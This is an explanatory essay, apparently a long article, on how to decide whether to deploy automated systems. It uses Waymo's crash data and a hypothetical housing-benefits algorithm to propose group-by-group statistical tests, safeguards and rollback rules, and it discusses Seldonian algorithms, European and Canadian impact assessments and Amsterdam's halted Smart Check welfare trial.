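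Better equipment can hide a worse driver, an effect Koopman and Widen call a *risk subsidy*. Suppose that, over the same distance, ordinary cars have 100 crashes, while new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when a computer does. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the ordinary fleet, although its computer driver crashes 12.5% more often than people driving the same cars. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off. That feature needed a human supervisor, so the figure is weak evidence about fully driverless cars.

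Even with a risk subsidy, the new cars make the roads safer overall if people would otherwise keep driving old cars without emergency braking. The objection is that the company could have offered a better option, the new car with a human driver, much as the housing office could have kept caseworkers for C.

Koopman and Widen also think that reducing deaths overall should not excuse negligence. A person who has saved many lives is still liable for running a red light and killing someone, and they want to judge computer drivers by the same standard. A company would then be liable for a crash caused by its car's negligent driving, even if its cars had halved the death rate.

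### Saving lives and changing who is injured

Even if automated cars reduce everyone's risk, they change who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city of a million, and automated cars would kill 20. If the two sets of deaths are unrelated, there is about a 0.2% chance that any of the 20 would have been among the 100. So everyone the automated cars kill would almost certainly have survived the year with human drivers. A Pareto constraint on persons, which rules out making any individual worse off, would forbid the cars. It would forbid most new junctions and speed limits for the same reason.

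The usual reply is that nobody picks out the 20 people in advance, and that each resident's yearly risk of death falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. This should satisfy anyone who judges a policy by each person's prospects. Those who judge by outcomes must also consider the 100 people human drivers would have killed. The cars also don't save people by killing the 20, whereas the air force would have saved people by killing others under the German aviation security law.

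This reply doesn't work for a group whose risk rises. If automated cars doubled the danger to pedestrians, we could not tell someone who never travels by car that the change had been a good bet for her. The rule against raising the risk to any category of road user would protect her, while still allowing that some individuals will be unlucky.

Choosing a victim during a crash is a separate matter. The German commission opposed sacrificing a bystander who had no part in creating the danger. To apply this, Koopman and Widen suggest that once a crash looks likely, the car may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but not in a way that would hit anyone who wasn't already in danger. A car about to hit a tree may not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this rule may not minimise deaths, but expect such cases to be rare.

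### Waymo's record

Waymo has published enough data for a partial check of the European rule. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. They divided crashes into 11 types and found no statistically significant increase in any type compared with human drivers. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower.

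Finding no significant increase does not show that there was none. At Waymo's latest benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about three head-on crashes with an airbag deployment over that distance. If Waymo's cars had had five, the increase would not have been statistically significant.

More driving has since made the evidence stronger. In June 2026, Waymo reported that over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the benchmark. The reduction was 84% for cyclists and 84% for motorcyclists. A later Waymo update covers 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. The table gives the update's figures for crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

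| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The mix of crashes has changed along with the total. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but almost half of Waymo's, although Waymo has far fewer injury crashes overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles and human drivers. This method works for companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent, which requires knowing how far the cars have driven.

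Waymo's benchmark includes an estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the human crash rate by almost half. Without this adjustment, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. An error in the estimate could easily create the appearance of a 10% improvement or hide a real one, but it couldn't explain a reduction this large.

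The benchmark covers all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, in cars of every age. It therefore doesn't show how Waymo compares with the careful and competent drivers in the British draft. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re gives better evidence on whether new equipment explains the result. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for recent car models driven by people. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury.

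The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by American insurers, also reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% *more* in Austin.

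If a regulator treated the residents of each city as a group, the Austin figure might count against Waymo. But the sample was small, and Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, so the two figures measure different things.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use motorways during the period, and they often drove empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure. Empty driving affects comparisons of passengers' safety but matters much less for pedestrians, who are as exposed to an empty car as to a full one. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can check whether their cars meet even the simpler standard of a positive risk balance.

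### Updates and missing groups

Waymo's totals combine many software versions, whereas the European experts want each update to meet the rule. The experts also compare each update with human driving, not with the version it replaces. Waymo's cars had 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, so an update could make the cars seven times as dangerous to cyclists as before and still satisfy the rule. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to compare each version with the previous one.

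The crash categories also can't show results by age, disability or skin tone. Waymo counts crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved, because the federal reports it relies on record only how severe that injury was. A crash that injured a child and two adults counts once. The categories don't separate Waymo's passengers from people in other vehicles either, so they don't quite match the European experts' list of road users.

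Suppose wheelchair users would be injured in 1% of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected with human drivers, or about one crash. If three of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes had injured wheelchair users, their number of injury crashes would have roughly tripled while the total fell by 93%. Even with complete records, an analyst could not be sure that wheelchair users' risk had risen, because three or more such crashes would occur by chance about 7% of the time if their risk had not changed.

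Respondents to the British call for evidence feared that sensors might miss children because they are short, that systems might fail to recognise wheelchair users, and that cars might have trouble with non-white faces, as some face-recognition software is known to. Several conceded there was little direct evidence either way. Some wanted records of crashes and near misses to include the age, disability or ethnicity of the people involved. Others pointed out that companies don't test their cars on dummies with a wide range of appearances and movements. Such tests would be quicker than waiting for crash data, and could reveal a car's failure to notice a wheelchair before anyone was injured.

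## Building the conditions into a deployment decision

Testing a car on dummies, or a benefits system on old files, protects people only if somebody has decided beforehand which results would stop the release. The table sets out a proposed deployment gate that specifies those results in advance. No institution uses the whole procedure, but most of its parts already exist separately.

| Step | Rule | What exists and what is new |
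|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The office publishes its groups, outcomes, baseline and margins before it sees results | Medical researchers register trials this way; few AI rules require it |
| 2. Floor | The office may not use the system for a group if that would push more of its members below an essential minimum | The minimum core exists in human rights law; using it as an automatic stop is new |
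| 3. Test for losses | The office must show, for each group, that the system is not worse than the old method by more than a set margin | Drug regulators accept such tests for medicines; requiring one for every group is new |
| 4. Justification | If a group would probably lose, the office must answer six questions with evidence | UN experts examine these matters in states, often years later; doing so before release is new |
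| 5. Conditions | The office must provide appeals, compensation, a staged release, monitoring and a way back to the old method | Public services and software companies use all of these, but rarely together |
| 6. Expiry | Approval ends on a fixed date unless the office passes again | Many licences work this way; approvals of public AI systems seldom do |

The office goes through the steps for each group separately, so a failure for C need not stop a release for A and B.

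### Fixing the comparison and the floor

The housing office would register A, B and C, along with smaller groups it has reason to worry about, such as self-employed people and people without a fixed address. It can't pick only convenient groups. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants states to break down their social security indicators by the prohibited grounds of discrimination, so the office can start from that list. It would register wrongful refusals and waiting times as the outcomes, and use the caseworkers' decisions on the same files as the baseline. It would also keep the caseworkers' earlier error rates on record so that later versions of the system can't slowly drift away from them.

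The list of groups still needs a limit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines six characteristics, including nationality and ethnic background, into 2,592 groups. If the office divided its 10,000 applicants into that many groups, the average group would have fewer than four members.

A floor that forbids leaving anyone below an essential minimum of 9,000 euros a year would rule out the old method as well as the new one, because the caseworkers already leave 100 eligible members of C below it. A workable floor must therefore bar the office from adding to the number of people below the minimum and require it to set a date for helping those who are already there, for example by paying refused applicants the minimum while they appeal. Under this rule, the office may not use the proposed system for C.

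### How much data a test needs

An ordinary statistical test assumes that two methods are equally good and looks for evidence against this. A result of "no significant difference" may mean that the methods are alike, or only that the sample was small. A *non-inferiority test* instead assumes that the new method is worse by at least a stated margin. The new method passes only if the data make this implausible, so a small sample makes it less likely to pass and be released.

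If both methods really have the same error rate *p*, and the margin is *m*, the number of people the office must observe under each method is about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)² / *m*².

The two numbers in the middle limit the chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and set the chance of passing one that is no worse at 80%. With C's error rate of 20%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 4,950 people per method, and a margin of ten about 200.

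C has 500 eligible applicants. If that many apply each year, the stricter test would take almost 20 years. The looser test is feasible, but it permits up to 50 additional wrongful refusals in C, and the proposed system would cause 30. An office that chooses a margin its data can support could therefore approve the loss it was trying to detect. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that auditors have had little guidance on how much data they need, especially when groups differ in size.

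The office needs far fewer files if both methods judge the same ones. Only the files on which the methods disagree affect the difference between them, so reviewers need to establish who was eligible only in those cases. If the methods disagree on 10% of C's eligible applicants, a two-point margin requires about 1,550 files in total, or roughly three years of applications, instead of 9,900.

### When "no loss detected" means little

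A small group's result can reveal little. For example, *MOTOR* (2023) describes a model that predicts medical events from patients' records. The model ranked patients' risks better than the strongest older method in almost every group. For the very small group of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, it scored 0.022 lower than that method, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.209 to 0.171. The difference was within the margin of error, as the paper notes, but the data would also fit a loss nine times as large.

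Who bears this uncertainty depends on the default. Suppose the housing office tries each method on a different set of 250 of C's files and runs one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Rule | Chance of release if the system wrongly refuses 20% of C | Chance of release if it wrongly refuses 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the test shows a loss | 95% | 52% |
| Release only if the test rules out a loss of two points | 14% | Under 1% |

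The office would release the harmful system about half the time under the first rule, and would usually reject a harmless one under the second.

Himmelreich and colleagues call these two attitudes the optimist's and the pessimist's, and apply them to a minimum standard that the system should meet for every group. If the system approved 74 of 100 eligible people in group C, the optimist could still believe that it approves up to 81% of all eligible people in C, while the pessimist would count on only 67%. Under the optimist's rule, an office can benefit from not collecting data, because more data might reveal that the system fails the standard. However, when the researchers trained models on growing shares of 18 datasets, scores on the optimist's measure generally rose, so the rule may not always have this effect.

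Some groups are so small that even the most extreme disparity would not be statistically significant, which *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls the "no-power" zone. Even in a group of ten, at least nine people must get a negative decision to establish unfair treatment if half of all people get one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of a disparity that chance can't plausibly explain, so a group in the no-power zone would add nothing to the score. A gate should instead record the group as unresolved, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for a good result.

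An unresolved group should normally stay with the old method. Otherwise it would have the weakest protection because it is small. But blocking the release for everyone would lead to 445 wrongful refusals in A and B because C is hard to measure. Keeping only C with the caseworkers avoids both results, but it could deny C a better system. If the system's true error rate for C is 15%, 25 people in C would lose support because the office couldn't yet show that the system was better for them. The office can limit this harm by running the system silently on C's files while caseworkers decide, and reopening the question once it has enough comparisons.

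Testing many groups makes it harder to avoid both false alarms and missed losses. With 20 independent groups and a system that changes nothing, there is a 64% chance that ordinary tests at the 5% level would show a loss in at least one group. Statisticians usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each test. In the example of 250 files, the standard correction would cut the chance of detecting C's loss from 48% to 11%.

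Non-inferiority tests don't need this correction, because the office releases the system for a group only if that group passes. But if each of 20 harmless results has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass is about 1%. An office that wanted an 80% chance of releasing a harmless system for everyone at once would need about two and a half times as many files per group, which is another reason to release group by group.

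### Algorithms with a built-in test

A developer can also put such a test inside the program that builds the model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour, *g*, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. The user also sets δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model. For every such measure, the algorithm must satisfy

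Pr(*g*(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For C, *g* could be the model's wrongful refusal rate minus the caseworkers' rate minus two points. The office would write a similar condition for every other group.

The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a promising model and the other to test whether that model meets each condition with enough confidence. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of its best attempt. The test data has to stay separate because a model can look safe on the data that helped to choose it.

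Thomas and colleagues tested this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with roughly 95% probability. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a standard algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the existing treatment. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The condition used in the diabetes simulation is close to what the housing office needs, because it compares the new policy with the old one.

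The guarantee covers only harms that someone has defined, and it depends on future cases resembling the data. An earlier draft, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), concedes that fully guaranteed versions often need too much data to be practical. A method that assumes almost nothing about the data needs about 3,750 files to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is no more than two points above an observed rate of 20%. The usual approximation needs about 1,080. For C, the algorithm would probably return "no solution found".

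This approach can be too cautious. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends it to effects that appear only after a decision, and points out that an algorithm could satisfy its guarantee by never returning a model. It therefore also requires that, if an acceptable model exists, the probability of finding one approaches certainty as the amount of data grows. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) address the same problem with more powerful tests and several candidate policies, since weak tests too often force a return to the old policy.

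An office that buys its software can't rely on these methods. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own result but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. The office can still test the purchased system on files the developer has never seen, but it may be unable to fix any failure it finds.

Newer work tries to limit how many individuals lose. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) proposes a method that gives people a new treatment only if a statistical test suggests it won't leave them worse off than the status quo. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so the test uses a cautious substitute based on what can be observed. With data from a randomised experiment, the method keeps the chance of harming a new person below a chosen limit. A limit of 1% would allow 100 expected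 losers among 10,000 applicants, and all 100 could belong to C. To protect C, the office would have to apply the limit within C as well.

### Questions for a likely loss

If a group's test points to a loss, the office has to justify the release, unless the floor already forbids it. The six matters come from the UN Committee's doctrine on backward steps, and the evidence in the last column is part of the proposal.

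| Matter | Question for the office | Evidence it must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | What does the deployment achieve for the same right, and for whom? | Refusals avoided in each group, with financial savings listed separately |
| Alternatives | Could another arrangement keep most of the gain without this loss? | Results on the same files for a split deployment, a changed model and an improved old method |
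| Participation | What did the affected people propose or oppose, and what changed? | Dated records from before the choice, with a reply to every objection |
| Discrimination | Does the loss fall directly or indirectly on a protected group? | Error rates by prohibited ground, and the cause of any gap |
| Impact | How long will the loss last, and does it affect existing benefits or the minimum core? | Forecast number of losers, their incomes after refusal and the time an appeal takes |
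| Independent review | Who outside the office examined the case, and could they block it? | A signed decision with reasons |

The Committee sets no pass mark, but a deployment gate needs one. A plan should be refused if a workable alternative avoids the loss, because the other groups' gains then don't depend on anyone losing. It should also be refused if it discriminates without justification. If neither applies, an outside body has to judge whether the gain is large enough, and the office should tell that body how much weight the office gives to a loss in the poorest group. This is still a moral choice, but the gate can require someone to state and sign it.

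### After approval

Approval should come with conditions. The office should first reduce the remaining errors, for example by having a caseworker read every refusal before it takes effect. People who win an appeal should receive full arrears. The Committee also lists guarantees of non-repetition among the remedies for a violation, so the office should check other files for the same mistake after a successful appeal.

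A staged release limits the damage if the tests were wrong. The office could begin with a fifth of the applicants in A and B and fix a stopping rule in advance. For B, it might check 200 eligible files and stop the release if it finds 25 or more wrongful refusals. If the system's true rate of wrongful refusal is 9%, as the office expects, the office would still stop by chance about 6% of the time. If the true rate is 14%, two percentage points worse than the caseworkers', it would stop roughly three quarters of the time.

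To monitor the system, the office should keep assigning a random sample of files to caseworkers as a current baseline. If the system decides every file, the office can no longer learn how caseworkers would have done. It also shouldn't rely on one automatic alarm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used artificial patient data to test an alarm for growing gaps between groups. The alarm's missed changes and false alarms depended more on which patients happened to be in the sample than on the disease, and a threshold that worked for one set of patients did not carry over to another.

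A *rollback*, or return to the old method, is possible only if enough caseworkers remain and stay in practice. Approval might expire after a year, or earlier if the developer changes the model. The office would then compare the new version with both the previous version and the caseworkers. This rule is stricter than the one European experts proposed for updates to self-driving cars.

### The housing office's decision

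In the housing-support case, the proposed system passes for A and B, whose error rates both fall. A real improvement is much easier to certify than equality, and with 750 of B's files under each method, the system would pass a two-point test about 94% of the time. The system fails the floor requirement for C, because 30 more people would fall below the minimum. Even without a floor, it would fail at the justification stage because the office has a better alternative.

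That alternative is to use the system for A and B and keep caseworkers for C. This split results in 635 wrongful refusals and leaves no group worse off, so it does better than full deployment on total benefit, on a group-level Pareto constraint and on any weighting that favours the poor.

The split costs more to run than full deployment. Suppose a caseworker's decision costs 100 euros and the system's costs 10. Counting only eligible applicants, the split costs 145,000 euros and full deployment 100,000. The extra 45,000 euros prevent 30 wrongful refusals, or 1,500 euros for each person who would otherwise lose 6,000. This calculation assumes that caseworkers stay as accurate when they handle only C's files.

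The office might improve on this split if it could use the developer's other versions. Version 4 was very bad for A and B, but using it for C alone would bring the total down to 625. With only 500 applicants, though, the office would struggle to show that C's ten avoided refusals weren't due to chance.

Routing people by group carries a legal risk. If C were an ethnic minority, sending its members to a different decision-maker because of their ethnicity could count as direct discrimination, which is usually harder to justify than indirect discrimination. Routing by income might also need to be justified, since the Committee's prohibited grounds include property. The office would find the routing even harder to justify if caseworkers took months longer than the system.

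Routing by type of case is safer. Suppose the system does worse than caseworkers for C because of 200 files with irregular earnings, of which it wrongly refuses 90 and caseworkers 50. Of C's other 300 files, the system wrongly refuses 40 and caseworkers 50. If every file with irregular earnings goes to a caseworker, whoever the applicant is, and the system handles the rest, wrongful refusals in C fall to 90, compared with 100 if caseworkers handle every file and 130 if the system does. The office would still have to check the results by group, because irregular earnings may be more common among some minorities and the rule could disadvantage them indirectly.

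Researchers have built systems that divide work in similar ways. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) uses one model to send each skin image to an AI trained for men, an AI trained for women or a clinician. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a program abstain in uncertain cases, where the old policy then applies. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this method kept the chance of adopting a worse policy at or below 5%.

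### Impact assessments in Europe and Canada

Existing impact assessments cover some of the gate's steps but rarely include a rule for when an office must stop. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some companies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. They then report to a supervisory authority. Like the rules for developers, this duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. It doesn't require them to compare the system with the old method group by group, and no particular loss triggers a refusal.

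The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in 2024. Users examine the context, consult affected people, rate possible harms and plan how to reduce them, then repeat the process as the system changes. They rate each harm by how serious, widespread and likely it is, and whether it can be reversed. These ratings would draw attention to a refused applicant who loses a home, though HUDERIA sets no numerical margin either. The method supports the Council's AI treaty. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights notes that each signatory can decide how far the treaty's measures apply to companies that aren't acting for public authorities.

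Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is more mechanical. Federal departments answer a questionnaire about an automated decision system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Systems at higher levels face stricter requirements, and those at the highest need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments publish the results. But a department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system with a raw score of 58% can drop from level three, where a human must make the final decision, to level two, where that isn't required. The score is based on the project's features and safeguards and doesn't measure whether group C loses support.

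### Amsterdam's stopped trial

Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check, a model that selects welfare applications for investigation, shows that an organisation can assess a system thoroughly and still lack the evidence for a clear decision. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists assessments of data protection, human rights and ethics. The city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

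The first version of the model had the opposite bias. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the training data and largely closed the nationality gap, but Lighthouse Reports found that this widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

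People who received benefits could advise on the project but could not stop it. The city's Participation Council, a body of 15 recipients and advocates, advised in March 2022 that the project should end. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

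Accounts of the 2023 live pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, nearly 1,600 of them. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The poor results that Lighthouse Reports found deserve more weight because they rest on the city's counts of correct and incorrect flags, but comparing the two methods on the same applications would have given much better evidence.

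The pilot may also have been too small to show whether the system was biased. If it had covered 800 men and 800 women, for example, and wrongly flagged 40 of the men and 49 of the women, a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. These invented figures match the 22% difference that Lighthouse Reports found between women and men.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. No trial can provide that certainty. If the city had fixed a margin beforehand, it would have had an achievable standard that could still rule out a bad model.

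The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city had spent roughly 535,000 euros, including 35,000 for an outside consultancy. Stopping was reasonable given the weak results, and running a limited pilot let the city do so before the system became permanent. But the city then went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process and postponed it several times. Under the proposed gate, returning to the old method would come with a deadline for fixing its known faults.

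### Cost, gaming and self-assessment

The gate takes time and money, and delay harms people. Every year the housing office waits, it wrongly refuses 445 people in A and B whom the system would not have refused. Releasing the system group by group prevents much of this harm, because A and B don't have to wait for C's results. Small offices could share test files and reviewers, and reserve the full procedure for decisions that can leave someone without a home, an income or medical care.

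Developers might also game the tests. If a company submits 20 harmful versions and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The office should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new files for each. It should also reject measures that give small groups less protection. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a method that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could give a wrong answer every time to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

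The harder objection is that the office would be judging itself, as the largest AI companies do under their own release frameworks. An outside reviewer should therefore choose the test files, hold back some results until the office has registered its groups, and have the power to refuse. Courts can provide a further check, though they usually act after people have been affected. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts that people called the Dutch ruling against SyRI pioneering because it was the first anywhere to stop such a system for violating human rights.

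Independent reviewers can also fail without noticing. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic tool that correctly identified the cause of a disparity in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong variables to examine, it found the cause in none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. A reviewer can guard against this by planting known errors in a copy of the test files, such as 50 wrongful refusals in one group, and checking that the audit finds them.
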